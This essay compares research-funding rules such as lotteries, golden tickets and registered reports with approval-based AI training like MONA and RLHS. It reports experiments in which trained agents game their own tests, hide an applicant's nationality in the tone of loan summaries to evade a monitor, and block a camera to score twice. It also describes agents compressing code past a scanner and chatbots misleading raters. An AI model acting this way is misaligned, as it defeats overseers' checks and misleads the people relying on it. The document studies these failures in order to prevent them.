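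After their appointment, the Howard Hughes investigators published more highly cited papers than the comparison group, and the difference was larger for the most-cited papers. The two groups published similar numbers of papers in the top 5% by citations for the first three years, and the Howard Hughes investigators pulled ahead only after four or five. They also published 35% more flops than the comparison group. A paper counted as a flop if it was cited less, after adjusting for its age, than the least-cited paper the scientist had written before the appointment. The Howard Hughes investigators' research topics were also more novel and more likely to change.

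The change in topics is better evidence than the flops that scientists funded by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute were exploring. Azoulay and colleagues reasonably take the flops as a sign that the institute did more than pick rising stars, since better scientists would not obviously produce more failures. But scientists who publish more papers of every kind will have more hits and more flops even if they take no more risks.

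Selection may still explain part of the gap. The institute was looking for exceptional people, and it may have recognized a boldness or talent that does not appear in a list of prizes and papers. Matching can't remove a difference that the researchers can't measure. The program also combines long funding, good feedback and freedom to change direction, so the comparison doesn't show which of these matters most. Azoulay and colleagues warn that the results may not extend to the much larger and more varied group of scientists who depend on NIH.

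The Howard Hughes Medical Institute still has to make a forecast, but about a person instead of a project. It can wait several years to judge the results because it has already paid for the work.

### Who pays before there are results

An inducement prize, in which a sponsor announces a goal and pays whoever reaches it, comes closer to judging by results alone. The Ansari X Prize offered $10 million for a privately built spacecraft that could carry people to the edge of space twice within two weeks. The team that won in 2004 had reportedly spent more than $20 million, which came from Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft. The sponsor did not have to predict which design would work and paid nothing for those that failed. But every team needed money before it could fly, so competitors and their investors had to judge plans in advance, as Allen did, and bear the cost of any failure.

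Prizes for past achievements help even less with the initial costs. Capecchi won his Nobel 27 years after the proposal that his reviewers had doubted.

The United Kingdom uses ex post review to fund universities. About every seven years, panels for the Research Excellence Framework (REF) grade the research that universities have already done, and public funding bodies use the grades to distribute about £2 billion a year. In the 2021 exercise, publications and other outputs counted for 60% of the grade, benefits outside academia for 25%, and the research environment for 15%. Universities submitted an average of 2.5 outputs per full-time researcher for a seven-year period, so they could leave out most failed projects.

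REF money goes to the university, which can use funds earned by successful researchers to support one whose last project failed. An individual scientist who has to live on prizes cannot spread the risk this way. But results take a long time to affect funding. A paper published in early 2014 did not affect a university's REF funding until 2022. A university that wants good grades may also prefer work that will be ready before the next deadline.

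Even NIH grants can work partly like prizes. According to Azoulay and colleagues, study sections want so much preliminary data that applicants have often completed, but not published, two of the three studies they propose. The new grant then pays for the studies that will support the next application. An established laboratory can keep this going for years, but a new investigator has no earlier grant to pay for the first studies.

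The preference for preliminary data may be one reason scientists now wait longer for their first R01. The average time between finishing a doctorate and receiving one rose from 7.25 years in 1965 to 12.8 in 2005. This preference is probably not the only reason, because scientists also have more to learn before they reach the frontier of their field, and many spend longer in postdoctoral jobs.

### Making results look better

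Someone who is rewarded for results can try to improve them or make them look better. The easiest way to make them look better is to leave out the disappointing ones. *Implementing open science and reproducible research practices in mental health research* cites a study in which 98% of positive antidepressant trials were published, compared with 48% of negative ones. A doctor who read only the published trials would think the drugs worked better than they do, even if every paper was accurate.

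Researchers can also reanalyze their data until something looks significant. By the usual standard, a test gives a significant result 5% of the time when there is no effect. If a researcher runs ten independent tests on data with no real effects, the chance that at least one will be significant is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. Ten analyses of the same data are usually not independent, so the chance is lower, but it can be well above 5%.

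*Study preregistration* describes a famous series of experiments, published in a leading journal, in which the psychologist Daryl Bem seemed to show that people could sense the future. Many critics attributed the results to practices such as running multiple analyses and selecting data. Bem's methods resembled those of many ordinary psychology studies, so some of those studies' less surprising findings might be equally unreliable.

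Researchers can benefit from luck without doing anything wrong. If 100 laboratories each run one careful test of a treatment that does nothing, about five will find a significant effect. If journals publish only those five studies, the scientists who ran them will get credit for a discovery, and readers will have no way of knowing about the other 95.

Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues, in *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioral sciences*, show how far published results can differ from what later studies find. In a sample of 200 papers from 2009 to 2018, they estimated that 89.6% of the reported results were statistically significant. They repeated studies behind 274 positive claims from 164 papers, usually with enough data to detect an effect of the original size. About half of the papers (49.3%) replicated by the usual test of significance. Among effects that could be expressed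 as correlations, the median fell from 0.25 in the original studies to 0.10 in the new ones.

A failed replication doesn't prove that the original finding was wrong, since the new study may differ in an important way or miss a real effect. Tyner and colleagues also expected some of the decline because they had chosen only positive claims. A study that overestimates an effect by chance is more likely to reach significance, so a collection of significant results will include too many overestimates.

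*Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery* cites research suggesting that when scientists' careers depend on publications, weak methods can spread over time without deliberate misconduct. A laboratory that uses small samples and flexible analyses may publish more than a careful one, and its students may go on to run their own laboratories the same way. Reward hacking in AI training is a similar problem.

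### Accepting a study before anyone knows the results

Registered reports are journal articles that reviewers judge mainly on their design. According to *Practical routes to preregistration*, the journal *Cortex* introduced them in 2013, and more than 300 journals have since adopted them. Researchers submit their question, methods and planned analyses before they collect any data. If reviewers approve the plan, the journal promises to publish the paper whatever the results, as long as the researchers follow the plan and discuss the findings properly. They can add other analyses later, but they can't replace the planned ones without saying so.

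*An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) compared 71 registered reports in psychology with 152 ordinary papers that tested a hypothesis. The results supported the paper's first hypothesis in 96% of the ordinary papers but only 44% of the registered reports.

Some of this gap may arise because researchers are more likely to use a registered report when they doubt an idea or want to check someone else's finding. But if ordinary papers reported every test, psychologists would have to be remarkably good at predicting results to be right 96% of the time. Scheel and colleagues think that less selective publication and fewer false positives in registered reports plausibly explain part of the gap.

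Other comparisons found smaller gaps. *Preregistration in practice* describes two that combined registered reports with studies whose plans were recorded but not necessarily reviewed. In one comparison, 64% of these studies had positive results, compared with 79% of other studies. In the other, the figures were 48% and 66%.

Fewer positive results would not be an improvement if the studies were also dull or badly done. Soderberg, Errington and colleagues tested this in *Initial evidence of research quality of registered reports* (2021) by asking 353 researchers to review 29 registered reports and 57 ordinary papers on similar topics. As *Questionable Research Practices, Low Statistical Power, and Other Obstacles to Replicability* explains, the reviewers rated eight of 19 qualities before they saw the results, so the results could not affect those ratings. They rated seven more after seeing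 the results and the last four after finishing the paper.

Registered reports scored much higher than ordinary papers for the rigor of their methods and analysis and for overall quality. The two groups did not differ in novelty or creativity, and ordinary papers did not score higher on any of the 19 measures. However, careful researchers may be more likely to choose the registered report format. About half of the pairs shared a lead author or a journal, which reduces this problem but does not remove it. Several members of the study team worked at the Center for Open Science, which promotes registered reports.

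The equal ratings for novelty slightly ease the worry that review in advance makes research cautious. But the reviewers saw only published papers, so they could not rate ideas that journals had rejected at the design stage or that scientists had never submitted. Gross and Bergstrom expect registered reports to discourage studies based on beliefs that reviewers do not share, for the same reason that grant review does. In their later paper, they add that the format may encourage scientists to take a different risk, that of finding nothing, because they would still get a publication.

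Bornmann and Schweiger (2025), in *Reforming research funding*, are more optimistic. They propose that funders support studies whose designs a journal has already accepted. They argue that journal reviewers might be more open to an unusual study because they would be judging its methods without worrying about wasting a grant. This could help a well-designed project that is likely to find nothing, but it would help less if reviewers thought the question was hardly worth asking. Bornmann and Schweiger also acknowledge that their proposal is better suited to research whose main product is a paper than to work on software or infrastructure.

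If Bem had needed a journal to approve his analyses in advance, he would have had much less freedom to choose among them afterwards. The same requirement could have stopped Capecchi, whose reviewers thought his experiment was not worth trying. Reviewers who judge a plan in advance miss what only the proposer knows, but judging by results rewards people for making their results look good. Judging by results is therefore safest when other people can easily check them. When they can't, a funder has more reason to insist on an approved design, even though it will lose some good ideas.

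## Funding rules meant to let risky proposals through

Funders usually have to pay before there are results to judge, so some still review proposals in advance but have changed how a panel's opinions become a decision. A partial lottery awards some grants at random among proposals that reviewers consider good enough. A golden ticket lets one reviewer fund a proposal that the rest of the panel would reject. Some agencies leave the choice to a program manager, and some pay for a project in stages so they can stop if it goes badly. These rules address different causes of caution, and few funders have checked whether they lead to better research.

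### Partial lotteries

The Swiss National Science Foundation distributes about $1 billion a year, and its reviewers grade proposals from A to D. According to 虎嗅网's *为什么越来越多科研基金，开始用抽签决定谁拿经费？* (2026), a Chinese account of a feature in *Nature*, the statistician Rachel Heyard examined these grades and found that the best and worst proposals were easy to identify. The rest formed a "cloud" of Bs, and the funding line ran through the middle of it. Reviewers added plus and minus signs to separate the Bs, though the differences may not have been real.

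Since 2022, the foundation has used a statistical model that Heyard helped build. The model gives each proposal a range of plausible ranks instead of a single rank. If there is money for 20 projects, a proposal that probably ranks between 3rd and 11th wins a grant, and one that probably ranks between 40th and 60th does not. If the range runs from 15th to 28th, the scores can't show whether the proposal belongs in the top 20. The panel can then draw lots among such proposals or reject them all.

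New Zealand's Health Research Council uses a wider draw for its Explorer Grants, which are worth NZ$150,000 (about US$87,000) each. Every application that passes review has entered the draw since 2013, according to *基金申请书难分高下，多国采用“抽签”打破评审僵局* (冯, 2026), another Chinese account of the *Nature* feature. Reviewers decide only which applications are good enough.

The case for a lottery is that rankings are unreliable near the funding cutoff. Wang cites another finding from the Australian study by Graves and colleagues, that 59% of the 620 funded grants would sometimes have missed out if different reviewers had scored them. Gigerenzer and colleagues quote a description of the present system as "a lottery without the benefits of randomness". The Transmitter's *How about adding an element of chance to grant review?* (2026) also argues that luck has always played a part among proposals above a quality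 threshold.

A draw can help a risky proposal that would otherwise narrowly lose. Suppose a funder has 20 places, 12 proposals are clearly above the line, and 24 more are in the band that goes to the draw. Each of the 24 has a one-in-three chance at the remaining eight places. If six of them are risky, two of those six will win on average, compared with one if only one ranked high enough to win without a draw. But a risky proposal ranked 60th never enters the draw, so a draw does not help a scientist whose reviewers rank her proposal that low because they think her hypothesis is almost certainly false.

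Lotteries might also change what people propose. *Piloting and Evaluating NSF Science Lottery Grants*, from the think tank Institute for Progress, argues that consensus review steers applicants towards incremental projects that are likely to pass. If a proposal only has to pass a first screen to enter the draw, its author has less reason to remove everything a reviewer might object to, though how much less depends on how strict that screen is.

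Recent trials give some evidence of how lotteries affect who applies. In 2022, the British Academy, which supports the humanities and social sciences, began awarding its small research grants by lottery among all applications that passed a quality check. Applications rose by about 70%, the share from Asian applicants rose from 13% to 19%, and the money reached universities that had not won these grants before. The academy has extended the trial to 2028. Its head of research awards said many scholars had not been applying because they assumed applicants at leading universities would win. But if the academy made the same number of awards, a 70% rise in applications would have cut the success rate by about two-fifths.

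A Hamburg foundation for innovation in higher education holds a lottery before review to decide who may submit a full application. The share of women among its grant winners rose from 38% to about 47%, and the estimated cost of review fell by about 68%. Holding the lottery first saves applicants and reviewers work, but a panel still reviews the full applications and may be cautious.

These figures cover applicants, winners and costs, but not whether the projects were riskier or the research was better. Applicants for Explorer Grants favored random selection by roughly two to one. Scientists in one survey rejected a pure lottery but accepted a lottery among proposals that peer review had already screened.

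Critics object that a project's value depends on how it fits with existing methods and open questions, and that drawing lots makes no use of experts' ability to judge that fit. This is a stronger objection to New Zealand's rule than to the Swiss one, which follows the experts' ranking and draws lots only where the ranking stops being informative. Politicians may also find it hard to defend awarding taxpayers' money by luck.

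A draw makes it easier to study what grants achieve, because only chance separates winners from losers within the band, and a funder can follow both groups and compare their results. That comparison would not show whether a draw chooses better projects than a ranking. Good Science Project's *High-Risk, High-Reward Research* suggests testing this by randomly assigning groups of proposals to either a lottery or the usual process.

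### Golden tickets

Golden tickets are meant for proposals that one reviewer loves and the others do not. Averaging the scores makes such a proposal look mediocre, and discussion may lower its score further, since Lane and colleagues found that criticism swayed reviewers more than praise did. Many scientists say they would choose disputed projects themselves, so a panel's average may also not reflect what its members would be willing to try.

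Villum Fonden, a private Danish foundation, has used the rule in its Villum Experiment program since 2017. In each round, every reviewer has one vote that guarantees funding for a proposal. In the published study of the votes, Carter Bloch and others interviewed and surveyed grant winners about how they perceived risk. The answers can show whether winners felt free to try something uncertain, but not whether the reviewers' votes picked better projects than the panel would have.

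Reviewers would often have a chance to use such a vote. Wang cites data from one Swiss funding call in which 53 of 239 unfunded proposals (22%) had at least one reviewer who voted above the funding boundary.

NSF's *FY 2027 Budget Request to Congress* (2026) includes money for a Metascience Unit, an office that would study how the agency funds research. Its work would include testing golden tickets "to make bolder bets on novel ideas". The request does not describe how the trial would work or how NSF would measure success.

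In September 2026, the agency's acting head confirmed the plan in a letter to scientists. Stone (2026) wrote in *NSF Leadership in a New Golden Age of Science* that NSF wanted to find ideas "too divisive for committee consensus". He also hoped that more independence would attract better reviewers. Proposals with a ticket would still have to meet a standard of rigor.

NSF's web page *Office of Metascience* says the new office will publish its experiments and findings. In *Researchers Skeptical of NSF Metascience Plan*, Zhang (2026) reports that some researchers fear the office could weaken peer review or allow political interference. Mary Feeney, a former director of NSF's science of science program, said the office needed to be independent and trusted. That concern is more pressing when a rule lets one person overrule a panel, because the result depends on who is given that power.

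### A test with rejected papers

A golden ticket is useful only if a lone supporter knows something that isn't reflected in the average score. Suppose one proposal scores 8, 4 and 4 out of 10 and another scores 6, 5 and 5, so their averages are the same. If all the reviewers are equally accurate and their errors are independent, the 8 is probably a large error, and neither proposal is likely to be better than the other. But if the reviewer who gave the 8 is the only one who understands the method, the first proposal may be much better.

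Wang looked for signs of such knowledge in reviews from the International Conference on Learning Representations, a leading machine-learning conference that publishes reviewers' scores even for papers it rejects. The main analysis covered 10,625 rejected submissions from 2017 to 2024, excluding 2020, when the scoring scale was different. Most submissions had three to five reviewers.

Wang asked which rejected papers the conference should have accepted with a few extra places. Each rule ranked the year's rejected papers and selected the top ones. Wang allowed at most 10% as many extra places as there were accepted papers that year. Wang judged the selected papers by their citation percentile, which is their rank among all that year's submissions by citations over about two years.

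One rule imitated a golden ticket by ranking papers on "minority support", the gap between a paper's highest and second-highest scores. Wang first subtracted the gap predicted from the average score and the number of reviewers. The paper with scores of 8, 4 and 4 would do well under this rule, unlike the one with 6, 5 and 5. The table compares each rule with a lottery among the rejected papers at the 10% budget.

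| Rule for choosing rejected papers | Citation percentile compared with a lottery | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Highest average score | +6.6 points | 4.1 to 8.7 |
| Highest single score | +5.6 points | 3.6 to 8.5 |
| Most disagreement in either direction | +1.9 points | −0.3 to 4.3 |
| Most minority support | −1.1 points | −3.6 to 1.0 |

Papers chosen by average score ended up 7.75 percentile points above those chosen by minority support, with a 95% interval of 4.35 to 11.09. Minority support did about as well as the lottery. Wang counted two rules as equivalent if the 90% interval for their difference lay within five points of zero. By this test, minority support was equivalent to the lottery at the 10% budget but not at the 5% budget. Wang chose the five-point margin after seeing preliminary results, which makes the test somewhat less convincing.

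A separate comparison used pairs of rejected papers from the same year with the same number of reviewers and the same average score. In each pair, one paper had at least one score high enough for acceptance and the other had none. Among the 698 pairs with citation records for both papers, the difference in citation percentile was 0.17 points, with an interval of about −2.6 to 2.8. So once the average score was known, having a supportive reviewer added no clear information about later citations.

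The minority-support rule may be a poor imitation of how reviewers would use real tickets, though. It favors papers with a large gap between scores, so it can select one that a single reviewer mildly liked and the others hated. A reviewer with only one ticket would probably save it for a favorite. The rule based on the highest single score may be closer to that, and it did only about one point worse than the average score. However, its advantage seems to have come from the average, since papers with one very high score tended to have good averages too. When Wang adjusted for this, the advantage disappeared. Reviewers using tickets this way might pick good work, but none that the panel would miss by going further down its own list.

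The setting also differs from grant review, because conference reviewers read finished papers. A lone supporter's private knowledge might matter more before the work is done. Nobody in the study used a real ticket, and reviewers who knew they had only one might have drawn on information their scores did not capture. Wang also had no citation records for about 30% of the rejected papers.

The largest gap in the evidence concerns breakthroughs. Supporters of golden tickets hope for a few exceptional successes, but Wang measured the average citation percentile. If one of 100 papers chosen by a rule rises from the 50th percentile to the top, the average rises by only half a point, even if that paper transforms its field. Two years is also a short time for unusual work to become known.

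The Good Science Project suggests another rule, which is to fund some proposals that receive both very high and very low scores. In Wang's data, ranking proposals by disagreement did 3.0 points better than minority support, but worse than the average score and not clearly better than a lottery. Such a rule might also be better at picking out risky proposals than novel ones. In an experiment that Wang cites, 605 reviewers gave more varied scores to descriptions of riskier projects. But reviewers at 49 journals disagreed to about the same extent at all levels of novelty.

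### Program managers and funding in stages

The Advanced Research Projects Agency-Energy (ARPA-E), a US agency for early-stage energy technology, asks outside reviewers for opinions but lets its program directors choose which projects to fund. A director can back an idea without persuading a committee, and one who oversees many projects can expect some to fail. Wang describes a 2024 study in which Anna Goldstein and Michael Kearney found that the directors favored proposals that reviewers disagreed about and ones they called creative. The projects the directors chose did not perform significantly worse in the short term.

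This is the closest evidence so far on how real overrides turn out. But the study could have missed a small loss, and short-term performance may be a poor measure of a technology that takes twenty years to reach the market. The study also did not compare the directors' choices with what a lottery or a strict ranking would have selected for the same money.

Discretion doesn't always improve choices, as Ginther and Heggeness found with NIH's training awards. NIH has proposed hiding exact scores from program staff, which would give them more room to choose. Marcum (2026), in *My Response to Proposed Changes to Reporting Outcomes from NIH Peer Review*, objects that a "competitive" label would cover everything from the 26th to the 50th percentile. Staff might then use the written critiques to make their own undocumented rankings. This would resemble the Swiss band, except that staff would choose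 privately instead of drawing lots.

ARPA-E's directors also set milestones and can end a project early. Staged funding of this kind makes a mistaken approval less expensive. Suppose a project costs $2 million, has a 10% chance of success, and would be worth $15 million if it succeeded. Its expected value is $1.5 million, so a funder who has to pay for everything at once should refuse. Now suppose the first $200,000 pays for a test that every project destined to succeed will pass, along with 20% of those that will fail. The project then has a 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2, or 28%, chance of continuing, and the expected cost is

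$0.2 million + 0.28 × $1.8 million = about $0.70 million

The funder can now expect to gain about $0.80 million from a project that was previously a bad investment, even if reviewers are no more optimistic than before and still think it will probably fail.

The benefit depends on how accurate the test is. If it also stopped 60% of the projects that would have succeeded, the expected gain would fall almost to zero. Scientists who fear losing their funding after a poor first result may also choose projects that look good early, as in Manso's model. A funder can reduce this danger by ending the project but continuing to support the scientist, as long-term programs such as Howard Hughes do when they let investigators change direction.

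Goldstein and Kearney also describe how ARPA-E's directors extend some projects and cut others short, but a description can't show whether the agency would have achieved more by leaving the projects alone. NSF plans to use staged funding too. Stone's letter proposes payments tied to milestones where the goal is clear, and small, quick grants for exploratory ideas that researchers can test cheaply.

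### More risk does not always mean better choices

| Rule | Cause of caution it acts on | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Partial lottery | Small, unreliable differences near the funding line | Changes in applicants, winners and costs; surveys of attitudes |
| Golden ticket | Averages and discussions that bury a minority view | Grant winners' perceptions at Villum; citations in Wang's simulation |
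| Program manager's discretion | The need for a panel to agree | Short-term performance of ARPA-E projects |
| Staged funding | The cost of approving a project that fails | Descriptions of practice; theoretical models |

There is evidence about outcomes only for golden tickets and discretion, and the evidence for tickets comes from a simulation. The surveys and interviews at Villum help show whether scientists feel able to take risks, but a funder can increase risk without choosing better projects.

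For example, suppose a funder replaces ten safe projects, each worth 1 unit, with ten risky ones, each worth 8 units if it succeeds. If each has a 10% chance of success, the average value per project falls to 0.8 units. If the chance is 15%, it rises to 1.2. Scientists in both cases could truthfully report taking more risk. The first round of results wouldn't be enough to tell whether the change had helped, because all ten projects would fail 35% of the time in the first case and 20% of the time in the second.

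Funders would therefore need to follow many projects for years and decide what counts as success. *New Science's Report on the NSF* (Faherty, 2026) argues that most proposed reforms cannot currently be judged, partly because there is no widely accepted, rigorous way to measure research quality.

A rule can also improve research without improving selection. If a lottery encourages scientists to submit bolder and better ideas, the funder may get better projects even though it picks winners at random. An experiment that applies different rules to proposals already submitted would miss this effect. IFP suggests that NIH choose at random which study sections use golden tickets, then track the novelty and impact of the projects they fund. The results would include changes in what scientists propose if applicants knew before writing which sections had tickets, but would isolate the effect on selection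 if NIH announced the tickets only after the deadline.

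## Training AI systems on approval instead of results

Funders use approval to choose among plans that scientists have already written. AI developers can also use it to train the system that does the planning. Paul Christiano, who helped develop the training of AI systems on human feedback, proposed a version of this in 2014. His essay *Approval directed agents*, on Arbital, describes an agent named Arthur and an overseer named Hugh. Arthur predicts how highly Hugh would rate each available action after thinking about it at length, then takes the action with the highest expected rating.

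A chess program that aims to win plays whatever moves lead to wins, but Arthur plays the moves he expects Hugh to think are good. Arthur acts only on ideas that look good to both of them, so the weaker of the two limits how good his decisions can be. A scientist applying for a grant is in a similar position, because a project has to convince both the scientist and the panel.

Christiano thought this limit might matter less than it seems. Arthur only has to predict ratings, so he can predict what Hugh would say with hours to think, a team of assistants or even hindsight. Hugh could also judge smaller decisions. If he rated how a chess program explores continuations instead of rating its final move, the whole system might play much better than he does. And if Hugh rated carelessly, Christiano expected a lazy agent, not one that worked against Hugh.

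Training an agent on approval does not always make it cautious. Suppose Arthur, the agent, thinks a bridge has a 1% chance of collapsing if he drives across it, and he believes Hugh, who rates his actions, knows whether it will. If Hugh always gives the best action a 1 and every other action a 0, driving has an expected rating of 0.99 and staying put has 0.01, so Arthur drives. Christiano proposes that Hugh reward the action that was best given what Arthur knew, and make the ratings reflect the stakes. If the best action still earned 1, but driving when the bridge would collapse earned −1,000 and staying put when it was safe earned 0.9, driving would have an expected rating of about −9 and staying put about 0.9.

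### How MONA removes the reward for later tricks

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) presents a training method with a similar aim, developed at Google DeepMind. Developers usually deal with reward hacking by changing the reward once they notice it, but this fails when they can't follow what the agent is doing. The team was most concerned about multi-step hacks, in which an early action that looks harmless makes a later trick possible.

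Ordinary reinforcement learning trains an agent to choose the action that maximizes

reward now + γ × expected reward one step later + γ² × expected reward two steps later + …

and so on until the task ends. Here γ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much later rewards count. If γ is 0, only one term remains:

reward now

Training on this term alone is "myopic", or short-sighted. It gives the agent no reason to do anything that pays off later, such as studying a program before changing it. MONA, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", therefore adds a second term:

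reward now + overseer's approval

The overseer's approval is an estimate of how much an action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. The agent can still learn to carry out long plans, but the overseer predicts where each action will lead.

Suppose an agent writes tests for a program and then writes the program. Thorough tests get an approval of 0.8, but the program gets a reward of 0.5 because some of the tests are hard to pass. Easy tests get an approval of 0.6, and the program gets a reward of 1. Ordinary training with γ equal to 1 adds the approval and the reward, which gives 1.3 for thorough tests and 1.6 for easy ones, so the agent learns to write easy tests. MONA trains the test-writing step on the approval alone, so the agent learns to write thorough tests. The overseer only has to find the easy tests slightly less useful than the thorough ones, and doesn't have to recognize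 them as the start of a trick.

Farquhar and colleagues proved that a MONA agent has no incentive to control what happens after the current step. It still has an incentive to influence the overseer's approval of that step, for instance by telling people what they want to hear. It could also take the first step of a trick by chance, because the overseer happened to like that step for other reasons. So MONA works best when each step is small enough for the overseer to judge.

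### Three experiments

The team compared MONA with ordinary training in three settings. In the two that used language models, both methods received the same feedback. They differed only in whether the reward for the second step also influenced what the agent learned to do in the first.

In the coding experiment, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash model had to write ten tests for each programming problem before solving it. Another model rated whether the tests were valid and correct, but was not instructed to check whether they covered the whole problem. Gemini was then rewarded based on how many of its own tests its code passed.

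Ordinary training taught the agent to write correct tests that were very easy to pass. One of the researchers gave an example in an interview, *David Lindner on Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval* (Filan, 2025). If the task is to count something in a list, the agent can test only an empty list, for which the answer is zero, and then write code that always returns zero.

The MONA agent scored lower on the reward used in training, but its code did better on high-quality tests that the team had held back. A developer who looked only at the training reward would have chosen the agent that wrote worse code.

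Filan pointed out that if the rater had cared only about correctness, easy tests would have earned as much approval as thorough ones, so MONA would have given the agent no reason to prefer thorough tests. Lindner agreed, but thought the rater had also slightly favored thorough tests without being told to. The team had also told the model it was a "bad programmer", because it was otherwise too good at these problems to improve. They believe telling it this subtly affected its learning.

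In the loan experiment, the agent summarized a loan application and then accepted or rejected it using only the summary. A monitor penalized any mention of the applicant's nationality. The team built the data so that nationality always predicted the "correct" decision, while comparing income with expenses predicted it 70% of the time. The agent gained 1 point for a correct decision and lost 1 for a wrong one, so an agent that ignored nationality could average at most 0.7 − 0.3, or 0.4.

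The agent with ordinary training scored above 0.4 and hardly ever triggered the monitor. It had learned to convey nationality through the tone of its summaries. When a teacher had an income of $61,468 and expenses of $61,113, it described a "very low debt-to-income ratio" if the teacher was Welsh, but stressed how little income was left over if the teacher was English. Changing only the nationalities in the applications sharply lowered this agent's score but did not affect the MONA agent's score, which was about 0.4.

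The last experiment was a game on a four-by-four grid with two boxes. The agent earned a point for each box it pushed into a hole, and a camera ended the game when it detected a box going in. The designers wanted the agent to push in one box. Ordinary training taught it to block the camera's view with one box and then push both into the hole, while MONA taught it to push in one and stop.

The overseer in this game was a formula that gave the value of every move for an agent playing as intended. When the team added random errors to its approval, the MONA agent played worse. Taking a few more future steps into account during training restored much of the performance, but taking too many into account brought back the camera trick. Developers could therefore choose a compromise between MONA and ordinary training.

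The team designed these settings to bring out reward hacking, and the two with language models lasted only two steps. The results are good evidence that the mechanism works, but weaker evidence about how much it would help an agent working for days on a realistic task.

### Where the approval comes from

MONA's protection depends on how the overseer determines approval. The table lists the six methods that Farquhar and colleagues describe, roughly from safest to least safe.

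| Source of the approval | Main weakness |
|---|---|
| The overseer predicts whether the action would help the overseer finish the task | Rules out plans that the overseer could not carry out |
| The overseer predicts how useful the action will be if the agent continues | Rules out plans whose value the overseer cannot see |
| The overseer relies on a better forecaster, such as a prediction market or a research team | The forecaster may expect a high reward without noticing or reporting that it comes from a trick |
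| The overseer finishes the task, in a simulator or in reality, and uses the result | The agent may steer the overseer into completing a trick unknowingly |
| The agent finishes the task in a simulator, and the overseer judges the consequences | The agent can learn any trick that works in the simulator |
| The overseer plays out the task in reality and calculates rewards as ordinary training would | The method is now the same as ordinary training |

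Approval that depends more on outcomes should generally lead to higher measured rewards and less safety. In the main experiments, the team had the overseer predict how useful an action would be, which they expect to be the right choice in many cases. People can often recognize a good plan that they could not have produced or carried out themselves.

The team tested outcome-based approval by changing the loan experiment. They gave each summary to a second model, which made the loan decision, and used the reward for that decision as the approval instead of having a model rate the summary. The second model did not learn during the experiment, so the agent could not train it to cooperate. But the tone of a summary affected the decision, and the agent learned to use tone to convey nationality again, even though training still rewarded only one step at a time.

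Filan worried most about overseers who can foresee a good outcome but not how the agent will bring it about. Suppose an agent proposes an unusual corporate structure that will make money by cheating customers. An overseer who correctly predicts the profits but misses the cheating may approve it. An overseer who can't see how it would make money has no reason to approve it, and one who understands the whole scheme will reject it. Lindner thought the problem would be rare when a person imagines the steps in detail but more likely with a prediction market, and he had no general solution.

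### A learned overseer

The overseer in the camera game had perfect knowledge of the intended strategy, which no real overseer will have. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, replaced that overseer with a learned one. Heath first checked the original comparison using results the MONA team had released. After ordinary training, the agent cheated in 91.5% of games and played as intended in 7.7%. With MONA and the perfect overseer, it never cheated and played as intended in 99.9%.

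Heath then trained two simple models on examples of play. One predicted how likely a move was to lead to the intended behavior, and the other how likely it was to lead to cheating. Heath used the difference between the two predictions as the approval. In the best run, the agent never cheated but played as intended in only 11.9% of games. In most other runs, it failed at the task.

As Heath acknowledges, this is weak evidence that learned approval is safe, because an agent that can hardly push a box into a hole has little opportunity to cheat. The best run also had only 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original work, and Heath tried most settings only once. With more training, the agent might have learned to play properly or found ways to exploit the learned overseer's mistakes.

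### Move 37

In 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo played Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players of the board game Go. AlphaGo's 37th move in the second game initially looked like a blunder to top players, but they later recognized it as brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues concede that such a move would be difficult or impossible to learn with MONA, because no human overseer could have predicted how useful it would be. MONA keeps an agent from learning strategies that its overseer can't understand, including excellent ones as well as harmful ones. Gross and Bergstrom's scientist with the neglected virus faces the same obstacle when she applies for a grant.

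MONA is also unnecessary in Go, because the rules define winning exactly, so a strange move that wins is a good move. When the reward only roughly measures what people want, a strange strategy that scores well could be brilliant or could be cheating, and the overseer may not be able to tell which.

Filan, who follows computer Go closely, doubts that Move 37 is the best example. Lee thought hard about the move, and the commentators seemed to understand it after a while. An amateur would probably have rated it poorly, but a top player might have rated it well. Filan suggests that some unusual openings found by later programs would be harder to approve, because they make sense only about ten moves later. Lindner replies that a group of experts could debate each move before rating it.

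An agent trained on approval can outperform its overseer. Suppose the approval is the result an expert would expect to achieve by taking over after the agent's move. Farquhar and colleagues proved that an agent trained perfectly on this approval earns at least as much reward on the task as the expert. It can do better because it picks the best move at every step, including moves that the expert would recognize as good but would not have thought of. Filan proposed measuring this gain by training a Go program on the approval of a strong amateur.

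Lindner expects the gain to be large in research. He finds it much easier to evaluate a research proposal than to come up with one, and often sees good proposals he would not have thought of. He thinks this kind of feedback could train an agent to do research much better than he can. The evidence from grants supports this only partly, because panels' scores barely predict which of the strong proposals will do best.

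Because of this drawback, Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for the AI systems of 2025. Those systems could do only limited damage, and developers could still detect and correct most reward hacking. For example, if an agent that was supposed to earn money started emailing ransomware, a basic scan of outgoing code would probably catch it, even if nobody had anticipated that crime.

The team expected this approach to become less reliable as agents became more capable. If developers used the scanner's warnings to train the agent, it might learn to compress the harmful code so that the scanner missed it. They compared such training to a weak antibiotic, which kills most bacteria but leaves the resistant ones to multiply. They thought developers might need MONA sooner for tasks where even rare hidden failures are unacceptable.

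### Feedback after the consequences

Approval in advance is a poor training signal if the AI system can mislead the overseer about the likely results. Suppose a shopper wants a television with 8K resolution, and a chatbot falsely claims that a certain model has it. The shopper may give the chatbot a top rating and discover the truth only when the television arrives. Training on that rating teaches the chatbot to mislead people.

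In *RLHS* ("reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation"), Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) proposed collecting the rating after the rater has seen the consequences, which can be simulated. After each conversation with the chatbot, a simulated shopper decides what to buy, and a model works out whether the product meets the shopper's needs. The rater sees this result before judging the conversation. The chatbot can't improve its rating by raising false hopes, because its claims don't affect what the product can do.

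The team trained small language models as shopping assistants, using another language model in place of human raters. They measured each shopper's outcome on a scale they called true utility. Buying nothing scored 0, and buying a product that lacked the required feature scored −1. A suitable purchase scored the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid, so paying $1,000 for a television when a suitable one cost $800 scored 0.8. As training on immediate ratings continued, satisfaction rose while true utility fell below zero.

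The team then recruited 200 people online to use one of two trained chatbots.

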